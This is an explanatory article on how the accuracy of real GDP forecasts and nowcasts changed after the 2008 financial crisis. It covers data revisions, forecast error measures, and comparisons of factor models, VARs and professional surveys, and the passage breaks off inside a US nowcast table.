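# Output forecasts before and after the 2008 financial crisis, and what updating within the quarter adds

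## What is being forecast, and how is accuracy compared?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP is adjusted for price changes, so its growth rate shows whether production is rising or falling. Central banks, governments and private firms forecast this rate for the current quarter and the next year or two. Some extrapolate from recent data with a simple equation, others use large statistical models or models based on economic theory, and many rely on the judgement of professional economists. Researchers rank these methods by applying them to past quarters and measuring how far the forecasts were from actual growth.

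The 2008 financial crisis changed that ranking. In *Forecasting and nowcasting real GDP*, Jansen, Jin and de Winter (2012) attribute the growing interest in models that use monthly data to the failure of simple quarterly models to signal the downturn. Each method's accuracy in those months depended partly on its design and partly on the data available when the forecast was made, which depended on how statistical agencies publish GDP.

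### A figure that arrives late and then changes

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates GDP from surveys, administrative records and company data, and the most complete sources can take years to arrive. BEA therefore publishes an advance estimate about 30 days after each quarter ends, a second estimate at about 60 days and a third at about 90. It revises these figures in an annual update each autumn and a comprehensive update roughly every five years. Between the advance and third estimates, GDP growth was revised by an average of 0.52 percentage points in either direction over 2000–2024 (BEA 2026). The average difference between the advance and latest estimates is larger, at 1.2 points (BEA 2023), because comprehensive updates also bring in major improvements to the accounts.

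Those are annualised rates, the American convention, which show how much the economy would grow over a full year if it kept up the quarter's pace. European agencies usually quote the change on the previous quarter. Growth of 0.5 percent on the quarter is about 2 percent annualised, and a quarterly fall of 2 percent is nearly 8 percent annualised, so a forecast error looks about four times larger when annualised.

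Estimates of a quarter's growth can change substantially between releases. BEA put US growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 1.6 percent in May, 2.1 percent in June and 2.5 percent in September. Its estimate for the third quarter rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent in four weeks (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The federal government shutdown of 2025 also delayed the release of estimates. BEA cancelled the advance estimate for that year's third quarter, and the first figure was due on 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended (*Economic Release Schedule Updates*, 2025).

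The European forecasters in studies of 2008–09 waited about two weeks longer than their American counterparts for a first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP. Jansen and colleagues give about six weeks as the usual delay in many countries. The euro area's own figure took about 45 days until April 2016, when Eurostat's *GDP up by 0.6% in the euro area* (2016) introduced an estimate at around 30 days. Eurostat now publishes flash estimates at about 30 and 45 days and fuller ones at about 65 and 110 (*GDP up by 0.1% in both the euro area and the EU*, 2026).

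Early GDP estimates were also less reliable during the crisis. Shrestha and Marini (2013), in *Quarterly GDP Revisions in G-20 Countries*, compared successive estimates for 16 large economies and found that revisions were larger and more often downward in 2008 and 2009 than in earlier years, although in some countries they were no larger than before. Shrestha and Marini suggest two likely reasons. Monthly surveys mostly reach large and medium-sized firms, so the sample may become unrepresentative when conditions change fast. Statisticians also fill gaps in early data by assuming that recent trends continue, and a sudden fall makes that assumption wrong. Forecasters late in 2008 were therefore often working from estimates of the recent past that were too high.

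### One quarter's calendar

Monthly figures on jobs, prices and factory output give information about a quarter long before its GDP is published. *Real-Time Forecasting with a Mixed-Frequency VAR* (Schorfheide and Song, 2013) sets out which data a US forecaster has on the last day of each month. The table applies this scheme to a forecast of first-quarter growth.

| Last day of | Latest GDP figure | Jobs, prices, factory output | Interest rates, share prices |
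|---|---|---|---|
| January | fourth quarter, advance estimate | up to December | up to January |
| February | fourth quarter, second estimate | up to January | up to February |
| March | fourth quarter, third estimate | up to February | up to March |
| April | first quarter, advance estimate | up to March | up to April |

At the end of January, the only data the forecaster has on the new quarter are financial prices. Data on real activity in January are available by the end of February, and data for February by the end of March. Until late April, new GDP releases only revise the previous quarter's figure. In practice, release dates vary, and consumer spending figures sometimes came out a few days after the month's end. Schorfheide and Song treated such a figure as already available in 28 of their 151 samples so that the quarterly model would not lose a whole quarter of data.

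The forecast origin is the date on which someone makes a forecast, and it determines which data the forecast can use. The horizon is the distance from that date to the quarter being forecast. A nowcast concerns the quarter still in progress, and a backcast concerns a quarter that has ended but has no published GDP figure yet. For example, a forecast of fourth-quarter 2026 growth is a nowcast if made in early December 2026 and a backcast if made in early January 2027, before the first estimate that BEA's *Release Schedule* lists for 28 January.

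Authors use these terms differently. Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin (2010), in *Nowcasting*, apply "nowcasting" to the present, the very near future and the very recent past. Schorfheide and Song count the current quarter as horizon one and call a forecast of it "one-step-ahead", whereas Jansen and colleagues use "one-quarter ahead" for a forecast of the following quarter. Forecasts with similar labels can therefore have horizons that differ by three months.

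Jansen and colleagues forecast each quarter eleven times, once in the middle of each month. For the third quarter of 2011, they make two-quarter-ahead forecasts from January, one-quarter-ahead forecasts from April, nowcasts from July, and backcasts in October and November, just before the first official figure is published. Comparing these forecasts shows how much each additional month of data improves accuracy.

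### Re-running the past fairly

Researchers usually test a forecasting method years after the periods being forecast. For each past forecast origin, they give the model only earlier data and record its forecast. The results depend on which data they count as earlier.

A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. A real-time test uses the vintages that forecasters had. Schorfheide and Song ran one with forecast origins from July 1997 to January 2010, estimating their models at each origin on the vintage then available. A pseudo-real-time test uses revised figures but accounts for publication delays. Jansen and colleagues ran one by downloading a single data set in January 2012 and, for each earlier month, removing the figures that, judging by the release calendar, were not yet out.

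The pseudo-real-time design takes less work, and it is often the only one possible where nobody kept the old vintages. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that it can make models look more accurate than they would have been. They expect it to have little effect on how the models rank, since all of them use the same revised data. It is more likely to distort a comparison with professional forecasters, who had only the early, unrevised figures.

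Neither design removes hindsight altogether. For their factor models (described below), Jansen and colleagues chose the number of factors that gave the smallest errors over the whole sample, 1996 to 2011. No forecaster in 2008 could have done that, and it probably favours those models somewhat.

When a series is revised, a forecast's measured error also depends on which figure it is compared with. Suppose someone had forecast 2.0 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The forecast was 0.4 points too high against BEA's May figure and 0.5 points too low against the September figure. Schorfheide and Song describe the literature as divided over which figure to use. The first release may be closer to what forecasters care about, while a later vintage is presumably closer to the true state of the economy. They used a later vintage, from January 2012.

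### Measuring the errors

A forecast error is the actual growth rate minus the forecast. The most common summary of many errors is the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), for n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ:

RMSFE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n]

The root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) is measured in percentage points of growth, and lower is better. Two errors of 1 and 3 points have squares of 1 and 9, which average 5, so the RMSFE is the square root of 5, or 2.24. The plain average of the two errors is 2. Squaring gives large misses extra influence. If a model's forecasts over ten years are off by half a point in 36 quarters and by 3 points in the other four, its RMSFE is 1.06, about double the typical error, and the four bad quarters account for 80 percent of the total squared error. One severe recession can therefore determine which of two models has the lower RMSFE over a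 decade.

Because economies differ in how hard they are to forecast, most studies divide by the RMSFE of a simple benchmark:

relative RMSFE = RMSFE of the model / RMSFE of the benchmark

The ratio of the model's root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE) to the benchmark's is below 1 when the model is more accurate. If the model's RMSFE is 0.45 and the benchmark's is 0.60, the ratio is 0.75. Some papers subtract one from the ratio and report a percentage. Schorfheide and Song do this, so a ratio of 0.75 appears as −25 in their charts, and zero marks a tie. Benchmarks also vary. Schorfheide and Song use a quarterly model with eleven variables, while Jansen and colleagues use a simple equation based on past growth, so the two sets of ratios are not directly comparable.

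The ratio of a model's RMSFE to the benchmark's can fall even as the model's forecasts get worse. For example, a model might have an RMSFE of 0.45 in calm years and 1.40 in a crisis, while the benchmark has 0.50 and 2.00. The ratio improves from 0.90 to 0.70, but the model's errors triple. When a study reports that a method "did better" after 2008, the absolute errors are worth checking too.

The RMSFE measures the accuracy of a single predicted number. Many models also produce a probability forecast, which assigns a density to every possible growth rate. The log score is the natural logarithm of the density that the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, and higher is better. Consider two bell-shaped forecasts centred on growth of 2 percent, a narrow one with a standard deviation of 1 point and a wide one with a standard deviation of 2. If growth is exactly 2 percent, the narrow forecast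 scores −0.92 and the wide one −1.61. If output shrinks by 1 percent, the scores are −5.42 and −2.74. The wide forecast therefore scores a little lower in ordinary quarters but much higher in a bad one, even though both forecasts have the same centre and hence the same RMSFE.

A Diebold–Mariano test checks whether the average gap in accuracy between two forecasts, usually measured by their squared errors, is larger than chance would readily produce. It starts by assuming that the two are equally accurate, and a handful of crisis quarters may be too few to reject that assumption even when the gap is wide. Jansen and colleagues skip such tests, saying that in practice they do not distinguish between models. Their rule of thumb is that a model is competitive if its RMSFE is less than 10 percent above the best model's and below the benchmark's.

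### The competitors

The usual benchmark is an autoregression (AR), which forecasts growth from its own past values. An AR(2) uses only growth in the last two quarters.

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts several variables jointly from their past values, so a change in interest rates, for example, can alter the output forecast. A quarterly VAR uses monthly series only as quarterly averages, and it normally uses no data from an unfinished quarter, even one that is two-thirds over. VARs can differ considerably in design. Schorfheide and Song's quarterly VAR has eleven variables in one system, while Jansen and colleagues run a separate two-variable VAR for each monthly indicator and average the forecasts.

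Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models start from economic theory, with equations for how households, firms and the central bank make decisions over time. Researchers usually estimate them on quarterly data, so in their standard form, like quarterly VARs, they don't use monthly data released during the quarter.

Mixed-frequency models combine monthly and quarterly data. A mixed-frequency VAR treats monthly GDP as an unobserved series, and a mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression relates quarterly growth directly to recent monthly values.

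A dynamic factor model condenses many indicators into a few common factors that evolve over time, on the assumption that most economic series rise and fall together. Jansen and colleagues reduce 72 monthly series to at most six factors. Because the factors are monthly and GDP is quarterly, these models normally count as mixed-frequency models too.

Professional forecasters may use any of these tools and then overrule them. In a European Central Bank questionnaire cited by Jansen and colleagues, panel members described 40 percent of their short-term GDP forecasts as based on judgement. The main American source is the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF), a quarterly survey that began in 1968 and has been run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990. According to its 2021 documentation, questionnaires go out after the advance GDP report at the end of a quarter's first month,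 and answers are due around the middle of the second. By then the panel has normally seen the employment report for the first month. A fair comparison has to allow for this timing, because a model run at the end of the first month uses less information than the panel had, and one run at the end of the second month uses more.

### Regimes and updating

Economists use "regime" for a stretch of time in which the economy behaves in one way. In this literature, a regime can be a calendar period, such as the years before or after 2008. Jansen and colleagues split their sample this way. A regime can also be a phase of the business cycle, an expansion or a recession, whenever it occurs. Chauvet and Potter (2013), in *Forecasting Output*, divide quarters by phase and report that forecast accuracy differs greatly across the cycle.

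The periods before and after 2008 each include both recession and expansion. The US recession of 2001 falls in the first, and the long expansion that began in mid-2009 falls in the second. A model that performs better since 2008 may do so in most quarters or only in the few when output was collapsing, and a split by date does not show which.

"Updating" is just as loose a word. Sequential updating means revising a forecast step by step as data arrive, and it covers three procedures.

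In state updating, new data change the model's estimate of the current state of the economy, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Suppose a model predicted that industrial production would rise by 0.2 percent in October, and the release shows a fall of 0.8 percent. The surprise is −1.0 percentage points. If the model's weight on such a surprise is 0.15, its nowcast of fourth-quarter growth drops by 0.15 percentage points the same day. Bańbura and colleagues call the surprise "news", and in their framework a release that exactly matches the model's prediction leaves the nowcast unchanged, even if the number is bad.

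Re-estimation changes the model's parameters. An AR model fitted to calm decades might imply that 30 percent of any shortfall in growth carries over into the next quarter. Adding two consecutive quarters of steep decline to the sample might raise that estimate to 40 percent, so the same shortfall would produce a lower forecast. Jansen and colleagues re-estimate their models at every forecast origin, as do Schorfheide and Song, so the forecasts they compare reflect both re-estimation and any state updating. Their samples start in 1985 and 1968 respectively, so one more month of data probably changes the parameters very little.

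When a forecaster combines several forecasts, reweighting uses new data to change each model's share of the combination without changing the model itself. Jansen and colleagues set the shares in inverse proportion to each forecast's RMSFE over the previous four quarters. If one model had an RMSFE of 0.5 and another 1.0, the first would get two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third. If their RMSFEs swapped over the following year, the weights would swap too.

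The three procedures respond to new data at different speeds. State updating can respond within a day to a monthly release. Reweighting on past accuracy has to wait until GDP is published, because forecasts are scored against it, and in Europe in 2008 that was about six weeks after the quarter ended. Re-estimation can begin as soon as any new figure arrives, but a parameter estimated on decades of data changes slowly unless the new observations are extreme or the method gives less weight to old ones.

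## How did the ranking of output forecasts change after 2008?

Most forecasting methods made larger errors after 2008. The errors grew at very different rates, so the ranking of the methods changed, mainly for nowcasts and backcasts.

### How much larger the errors became

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) found in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis* (2014) that its projections had repeatedly overestimated growth. They underestimated the depth of the slump and later overstated the recovery. The OECD calculated that the forecasts it issued each May from 2007 to 2012 overestimated the next year's growth by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

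In the crisis years, the errors were larger for countries with more foreign trade and a larger foreign bank presence. During the recovery, the OECD kept assuming that the euro area crisis would stabilise or ease, and growth fell short of forecasts in countries where bond spreads (the extra interest that riskier governments pay) stayed higher than assumed. According to the UK's official fiscal forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the OECD also traced much of its error to neglecting financial conditions and now uses indices of those conditions. The 2014 review also found that the OECD's errors were about as large during the first oil price shock of the 1970s. Large errors in 2008–09 are therefore weak evidence that forecasting methods had deteriorated, because any method may fail in a shock of that size.

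Simple benchmarks show how much harder growth became to predict over short horizons, because their method stays the same from year to year. The RMSFE of nowcasts from Jansen and colleagues' AR model rose from 0.33 to 1.08 percentage points of quarterly growth for the euro area, and from 0.65 to 1.52 for Germany. *Improving model-based near-term GDP forecasts by subjective forecasts* (Jansen and de Winter, 2016) used a simpler benchmark for the G7 countries, a random walk with drift, which in effect predicts that growth will equal its average over the previous 15 years. The benchmark's RMSFE rose in all seven countries after 2008, by half in the United States and almost fourfold in the United Kingdom.

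### Eleven models for the euro area

Jansen and colleagues split their 63 quarters into 48 from 1996 to 2007 and 15 from the start of 2008 to the third quarter of 2011. Six of their eleven models make a separate forecast from each of the 72 monthly indicators and then average the forecasts. The other five condense the indicators into factors before forecasting.

A bridge equation fills in an indicator's missing months with a simple autoregression, averages the months into quarters and relates GDP growth to those averages. A static factor model relates growth in the quarter of interest directly to quarterly averages of factors. Unlike a dynamic factor model, it has no equation for how the factors evolve.

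The table gives euro-area nowcast results, averaged over the three months of the quarter. The values in the last two columns are each ratio multiplied by the benchmark's RMSFE, so they are approximate.

| Model | Relative RMSFE, 1996–2007 | Relative RMSFE, 2008–2011 | RMSFE in points, 1996–2007 | RMSFE in points, 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR benchmark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.08 |
| Quarterly VAR | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 1.04 |
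| Bridge equation | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| MIDAS | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR with a factor | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Static factor model | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The quarterly VAR fell from ninth of the eleven models before the 2008 crisis to last after it. It was 4 percent more accurate than the benchmark in both periods, but the other models became more accurate relative to the benchmark. The errors of both the quarterly VAR and the benchmark more than tripled.

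The dynamic factor model moved the most in the ranking. Before 2008 it was tenth, barely better than the AR model and a little behind the quarterly VAR. From 2008 it was first by a clear margin because its accuracy deteriorated least, although its error still almost doubled, from about 0.32 to 0.60 points.

Over the whole sample, the dynamic factor model's relative RMSFE was 0.68 and the quarterly VAR's was 0.96. This ranking hides the change after 2008 because it largely reflects 2008–2011. The 15 quarters from 2008 make up less than a quarter of the sample but account for about 77 percent of the benchmark's total squared error. The 0.68 therefore doesn't show that the dynamic factor model nowcast euro-area output well before 2008.

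The choice of model also mattered more. Before 2008, as many as five of the eleven models produced competitive nowcasts for the euro area, meaning within 10 percent of the best. In the crisis years, only the dynamic factor model did. Across all the economies, Jansen and colleagues counted about twice as many competitive models before 2008 as after.

### The same test in five countries

Jansen and colleagues ran the same models for the euro area's five largest economies. Each cell below gives the nowcast figure for 1996–2007 and then for 2008–2011.

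| Country | AR benchmark, RMSFE in points | Quarterly VAR, relative | Static factor model, relative | Dynamic factor model, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.65 / 1.52 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.59 |
| France | 0.33 / 0.77 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.65 |
| Italy | 0.50 / 1.14 | 0.96 / 1.01 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.80 / 0.66 |
| Spain | 0.27 / 0.82 | 1.10 / 0.98 | 1.19 / 0.72 | 1.08 / 0.54 |
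| Netherlands | 0.52 / 1.04 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.63 |

The dynamic factor model had the most accurate nowcasts in every country after 2008, while the quarterly VAR stayed close to the AR benchmark both before and after. In France and Italy, the dynamic factor model was already the best nowcaster before 2008, and the crisis widened its lead. In Spain, none of the eleven models beat the benchmark before 2008, but afterwards the dynamic factor model's error was 46 percent smaller than the benchmark's.

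A forecaster who picked the model with the best record at the end of 2007 would have chosen the model that forecast best from 2008 in France and Italy. In the euro area and the Netherlands, the same rule would have selected the static factor model, which came second from 2008. In Germany three models were practically tied, including a bridge equation that later fell well behind. The rule would have failed badly only in Spain, where the AR model had the best record. Past rankings were therefore a reasonable guide to the better family of models, but they gave little indication of how much the choice would soon matter.

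### Which features of the models mattered

Several of the eleven models differ in just one feature, so Jansen and colleagues could estimate what each feature contributed by comparing pairs of models. They averaged the results over the euro area and four of the countries, leaving out Spain.

Condensing the indicators into a factor, instead of averaging many separate forecasts, cut the RMSFE of nowcasts by 3 percent before 2008 and by 8 percent after. For backcasts, the reductions were 6 and 17 percent. But it made forecasts at longer horizons worse, raising the RMSFE two quarters ahead by 4 percent before 2008 and by 8 percent after.

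The gain from combining monthly and quarterly data depended on the method. MIDAS regressions were no better than bridge equations at most horizons, and the differences were within about 3 percent even in the crisis years. Before 2008, the mixed-frequency VAR's nowcasts were no more accurate than the quarterly VAR's, but afterwards their error was 11 percent smaller. Whether a model is classed as mixed-frequency is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. A bridge equation, which Jansen and colleagues class as a quarterly model because its final regression is quarterly, was slightly more accurate than the mixed-frequency VAR for the euro area in both periods.

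Some of the weaker models average separate forecasts, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting those forecasts better might narrow the gap to the factor models. Their quarterly VAR averages 72 two-variable systems, so its poor result may not apply to a single large VAR.

The new ranking held only at short horizons. Over the eleven monthly forecasts made for each quarter, the dynamic factor model's RMSFE fell by 22 percent before 2008 and by 58 percent in the crisis years. Two quarters ahead, when the monthly data did not yet cover the quarter being forecast, no model had a useful lead. For the euro area in the crisis years, the relative RMSFE at that horizon was 0.99 for the dynamic factor model and 1.02 for the quarterly VAR. The factor models' forecasts reflected the collapse sooner once it had begun, but did not predict it.

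### Did professional judgement gain or lose value?

Jansen and colleagues also compared their models with Consensus Forecasts, in which the firm Consensus Economics publishes the average prediction of private-sector analysts. The analysts submit their quarterly GDP forecasts early in the third month of each quarter.

Before 2008 the Consensus nowcast was the least accurate of thirteen methods (the eleven models, the AR benchmark and the survey itself) for every economy except Germany, where it was the most accurate. In the crisis years it ranked between second and fourth for the other five economies and sixth for Germany. The Consensus forecast two quarters ahead was the most accurate for every economy except Germany. Its lead was 1 or 2 percent for the euro area, France and Italy, 10 percent for the Netherlands and 12 percent for Spain.

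This comparison puts the survey at a disadvantage. The models used revised data that the analysts did not have. The survey is new in only one month in three, but the nowcast figures average all three months, so in two of them a model with new data is compared with an old survey. The survey is also compared with the best model for each country, which nobody could have identified in advance.

Jansen and de Winter removed much of this disadvantage. For each G7 country, they assembled the data vintages available to forecasters in each month from 1999 to 2013, and they measured errors against an early GDP estimate. They used only a dynamic factor model, estimated on the most recent 15 years of data. To avoid choosing the number of factors with hindsight, they averaged the forecasts of all 42 specifications they considered.

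The next table compares the model's nowcast in the third month of the quarter with the Consensus nowcast published that month. Each cell gives the figure for 1999–2007 first and the figure for 2008–2013 second.

| Country | Dynamic factor model, relative to benchmark | Consensus, relative to benchmark | Consensus, relative to dynamic factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.91 / 0.35 | 1.11 / 0.55 |
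| France | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.58 | 1.05 / 0.72 |
| Germany | 0.99 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.69 / 0.84 |
| Italy | 0.97 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.61 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| Japan | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.71 | 1.03 / 1.06 |
| United Kingdom | 0.79 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 1.01 / 0.65 |
| United States | 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.70 |

Consensus nowcasts, which draw on analysts' judgement, improved relative to the model's in five of the seven countries after 2008. Before 2008, a fresh Consensus nowcast was clearly better than the model's only in Germany, and moderately better in the United States. From 2008 it was better everywhere except Japan, and in Canada its RMSFE was little more than half the model's. In Germany the analysts' lead shrank because the model improved against the benchmark and they did not.

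In two countries, the United States and Canada, the analysts' errors also became smaller in absolute terms. Multiplying the ratios by the benchmark's RMSFE gives a Consensus error of about 0.36 points before 2008 and 0.32 after for the United States, and 0.35 and 0.27 for Canada. The model's errors grew in both countries. Errors generally rose after 2008, and the clearest exceptions involve forecasters who could use judgement.

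The analysts' advantage fades as the survey ages. Two months after publication, when the quarter had ended but its GDP figure was still unpublished, the Consensus forecast for the United States was only 7 percent more accurate than the updated model, down from 30 percent when fresh. In Italy the survey went from 13 percent more accurate than the model to 21 percent less accurate. In Canada and the United Kingdom, however, the old survey still beat the updated model by about 30 percent or more. The age of the survey therefore accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies. For Germany and Italy, the survey and the model were about equally accurate in the first two months of a quarter, when the latest survey dated from before the quarter began.

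Jansen and de Winter also combined the two sources:

combined forecast = β × Consensus + (1 − β) × dynamic factor model

They re-estimated β every month from past errors. Its average across the countries for fresh surveys rose to between 0.8 and 0.9 in the last years of the sample. Adding the survey to the model greatly reduced the model's error after 2008. For third-month nowcasts, the error fell by 41 percent in Canada, 32 percent in the United Kingdom and 28 percent in the United States. Adding the model to a fresh survey mostly brought no gain. When Jansen and colleagues combined statistical models with each other, they cut the error of the best model's nowcast by at most 4 percent over the whole sample, and the gains were generally smaller in the crisis years. The models apparently extract much the same information from the same data, while analysts add different information.

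The reason the analysts improved is less certain. Jansen and de Winter suggest that analysts put more effort into forecasting in volatile times, and that a mechanical procedure copes poorly with extreme observations. They also say their comparison is flawed for the early years, because analysts in 1999 probably used simpler statistical tools than a modern factor model. The model may therefore look better before 2008 than anything a forecaster could have run at the time. Some of the apparent gain in judgement could then come from analysts adopting better models, since their published forecasts combine model results and opinion, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

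### Six US models and the professionals, recession by recession

American data go back further and give a different impression of how new the professionals' advantage was. *The Diversity of Forecasts from Macroeconomic Models of the U.S. Economy* (Wieland and Wolters, 2010) ran six quarterly models through five recessions, using the data available at the time. One is a Bayesian VAR, which limits overfitting by pulling its coefficients towards preset values. The other five are structural models, which derive some or all of their equations from economic theory. Two of these are large DSGE models of the kind central banks use. Wieland and Wolters compared the average of the six forecasts with the average SPF forecast and with the Greenbook, the forecast that Federal Reserve staff prepare for policymakers and release about five years later.

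Their errors are annualised, unlike the quarterly ones above.

| Period around recession | Nowcast: models | Nowcast: SPF | Nowcast: Fed staff | Four quarters ahead: models | Four quarters ahead: SPF | Four quarters ahead: Fed staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 Q1 – 1981 Q3 | 5.13 | – | 5.05 | 4.84 | – | 5.32 |
| 1981 Q4 – 1983 Q4 | 3.68 | 2.14 | 2.42 | 4.33 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| 1990 Q1 – 1992 Q1 | 2.50 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 2.80 | 2.37 | 2.18 |
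| 2000 Q4 – 2002 Q4 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.28 | 2.19 | 2.13 | 2.18 |
| 2007 Q4 – 2009 Q3 | 3.91 | 1.94 | – | 5.62 | 5.39 | – |

Around the 2008 recession, the nowcast error of the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) was half that of the average quarterly model. The gap was almost as wide in the early 1980s and slightly wider in the early 1990s. It was absent only around the mild 2001 recession. The SPF's lead in 2008–09 was therefore a return to the earlier pattern. Its nowcasts were also a little more accurate in 2007–09 than in 2000–02, although the later recession was far deeper.

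The same is not true a year ahead, where the SPF's error in 2007–09 was 5.39 points and the models' was 5.62, a difference of 4 percent. In the third quarter of 2008, the average SPF forecast was still for a slowdown in the fourth quarter and stronger growth early in 2009, and the models predicted no decline. The forecasts diverged only in the fourth quarter, when the SPF forecasters cut their estimates drastically after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. From the second quarter of 2009, several of the models predicted the recovery about as well as the SPF did.

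To see how much of the gap came from knowledge of the current quarter, Wieland and Wolters reran the models with the SPF's nowcast as a starting point. For one of the large DSGE models, this reduced the error one quarter ahead in 2007–09 from 4.81 to 4.24, closing more than a third of the gap to the SPF's 3.30. The error four quarters ahead barely changed (5.85 and 5.86).

Averaging also explains some of the panel's strength. Individual SPF members' nowcast errors ranged from 1.06 to 12.95 in this recession, and the average member's error was 5.62, compared with 3.99 for the average single model. The panel's mean forecast outperformed the models, but a policymaker who relied on one randomly chosen member could have done much worse than with any of the six models.

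### How firm are these rankings?

The evidence for the period after 2008 covers only 15 quarters in the European study, 24 in the G7 study and eight in the American one. The number of countries adds less evidence than it seems to, and six agreeing results for one shock are closer to one result than to six. The shock hit all the countries at nearly the same time, the euro area is largely the sum of its five biggest members, and three of those members are also in the G7.

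Short samples also weaken the formal tests. Suppose that one model's whole advantage comes from k of n quarters, with the same gap in squared error in each of them and no gap in the rest. Ignoring corrections for correlation between quarters, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is then

√[k(n − 1) / (n − k)]

With two such quarters out of 15, the test statistic is 1.47, below the minimum of 1.65 or more needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The formula does not include the size of the gap, so an advantage ten times larger in those two quarters would be no more significant.

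Before 2008, the dynamic factor model's third-month nowcast for the United States had an RMSFE of 0.82 relative to the benchmark, a gain that Jansen and de Winter found significant at the 1 percent level. After 2008 the ratio was 0.61, so the gain was about twice as large, but it was not significant even at the 10 percent level. The model's gain over the benchmark was not significant at the 5 percent level in any of the seven countries after 2008. This lack of significance reflects the small number of quarters more than the model's performance.

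Hindsight affects the results in two ways. Researchers split the samples at the start of 2008 because they knew what happened next, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. In the European study, Jansen and colleagues also chose the factors using errors from the whole sample, and the years from 2008 account for most of those errors. This probably favoured versions of the factor models that suited the crisis, which may be why the euro-area dynamic factor model looks so ordinary before 2008 and so good afterwards. Its lead over the static factor model is only 0.02 in France, Italy and the Netherlands, which is too small to be reliable given this problem. The ranking of the bridge equation, MIDAS and the mixed-frequency VAR is no more certain, since their ratios for the euro area lie between 0.83 and 0.86.

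The lead of factor models over the quarterly VAR is much more robust. For nowcasts in the crisis years, it was at least 0.24 in relative RMSFE in all six economies, far more than the choice of factors is likely to explain. The static factor model also led the quarterly VAR before 2008 everywhere except Spain. The G7 study, which chose the number of factors without hindsight, also found that the dynamic factor model's average gain over a simple benchmark roughly doubled after 2008, from 11 to 20 percent for nowcasts and from 18 to 39 percent for backcasts.

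The lead of fresh professional nowcasts over the factor model after 2008 is also well supported. It was significant at 5 percent or better in Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, despite only 24 quarters of data. The test statistic is larger when an advantage is consistent, and the analysts' lead was evidently spread over more than one or two quarters. The evidence that this lead was new in 2008 is weaker, because it comes from a comparison with a model that analysts did not have in 1999, and because American professionals were well ahead of quarterly models in two of the three earlier recessions for which SPF forecasts exist.

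## Is the shift about dates, or about a few recession quarters?

A split at the start of 2008 cannot show whether models with many monthly indicators now forecast better in ordinary quarters or only did much better in the few quarters when output was falling. If the change was lasting, these models should have kept their lead through the long expansion that began in mid-2009. If the lead came from the recession, it should have faded in that expansion, and a similar lead should appear in recessions before 2008.

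### Sorting quarters by phase

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, dates the start and end of each US recession. Chauvet and Potter used these dates to split real-time forecasts of US growth from 1992 to 2010 into recession and expansion quarters. Eleven of the 76 quarters fell in recessions, four in 2001 and seven between late 2007 and mid-2009.

One study compared an AR(2) with nonlinear autoregressions, a DSGE model, several VARs, a factor model and the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. In expansions, the simple autoregressions were the most accurate, although the DSGE model and a VAR with financial variables did fairly well. In recessions, errors were much larger and most models forecast badly.

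The best forecasts in recessions came from an autoregression with one extra term, the probability that the economy is in recession. A Markov-switching factor model estimates that probability from several indicators, assuming that the economy moves between unobserved expansion and recession states. The Blue Chip forecasts were about as accurate on average, but the switching model did better on the timing and depth of the fall in output. Chauvet and Potter concluded that forecasters could gain a lot by using one model for normal times and another for abrupt changes.

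The sample contains only two recessions, so the switching model's lead depends on 11 quarters, seven of them from one recession. Chauvet and Potter also made their forecasts once a quarter, so their results do not show how the ranking changes as monthly data arrive.

### Where a 22 percent gain came from

*Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (Siliverstovs, 2019) makes the same split for a mixed-frequency model that Carriero, Clark and Marcellino published in 2015. The model relates quarterly growth to its own recent values and to monthly values of up to 12 closely watched indicators, including employment, industrial production, retail sales, housing starts, share prices and a survey of manufacturers. Each monthly value has its own coefficient, so employment in January, February and March has three. The largest version has 34 terms, and Bayesian priors pull the coefficients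 towards zero. A smaller version uses five indicators.

The test used the data vintages available at the time and covered 107 quarters, from the start of 1985 to the third quarter of 2011. Fourteen of those quarters were in recession: three in 1990–91, four in 2001 and seven in 2007–09. Siliverstovs made each forecast four times, at the end of the first week of each month of the quarter and again a month later, a few weeks before the advance GDP estimate. The table gives the RMSFE in annualised percentage points, measured against BEA's second estimate. The versions of the model shown there keep the size of the random shocks constant. Letting it vary did not systematically improve the point forecasts.

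| Quarters | Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the quarter | Relative to AR(2), after the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 107 | AR(2) | 2.237 | 2.102 | 2.081 | 2.074 | 1.00 |
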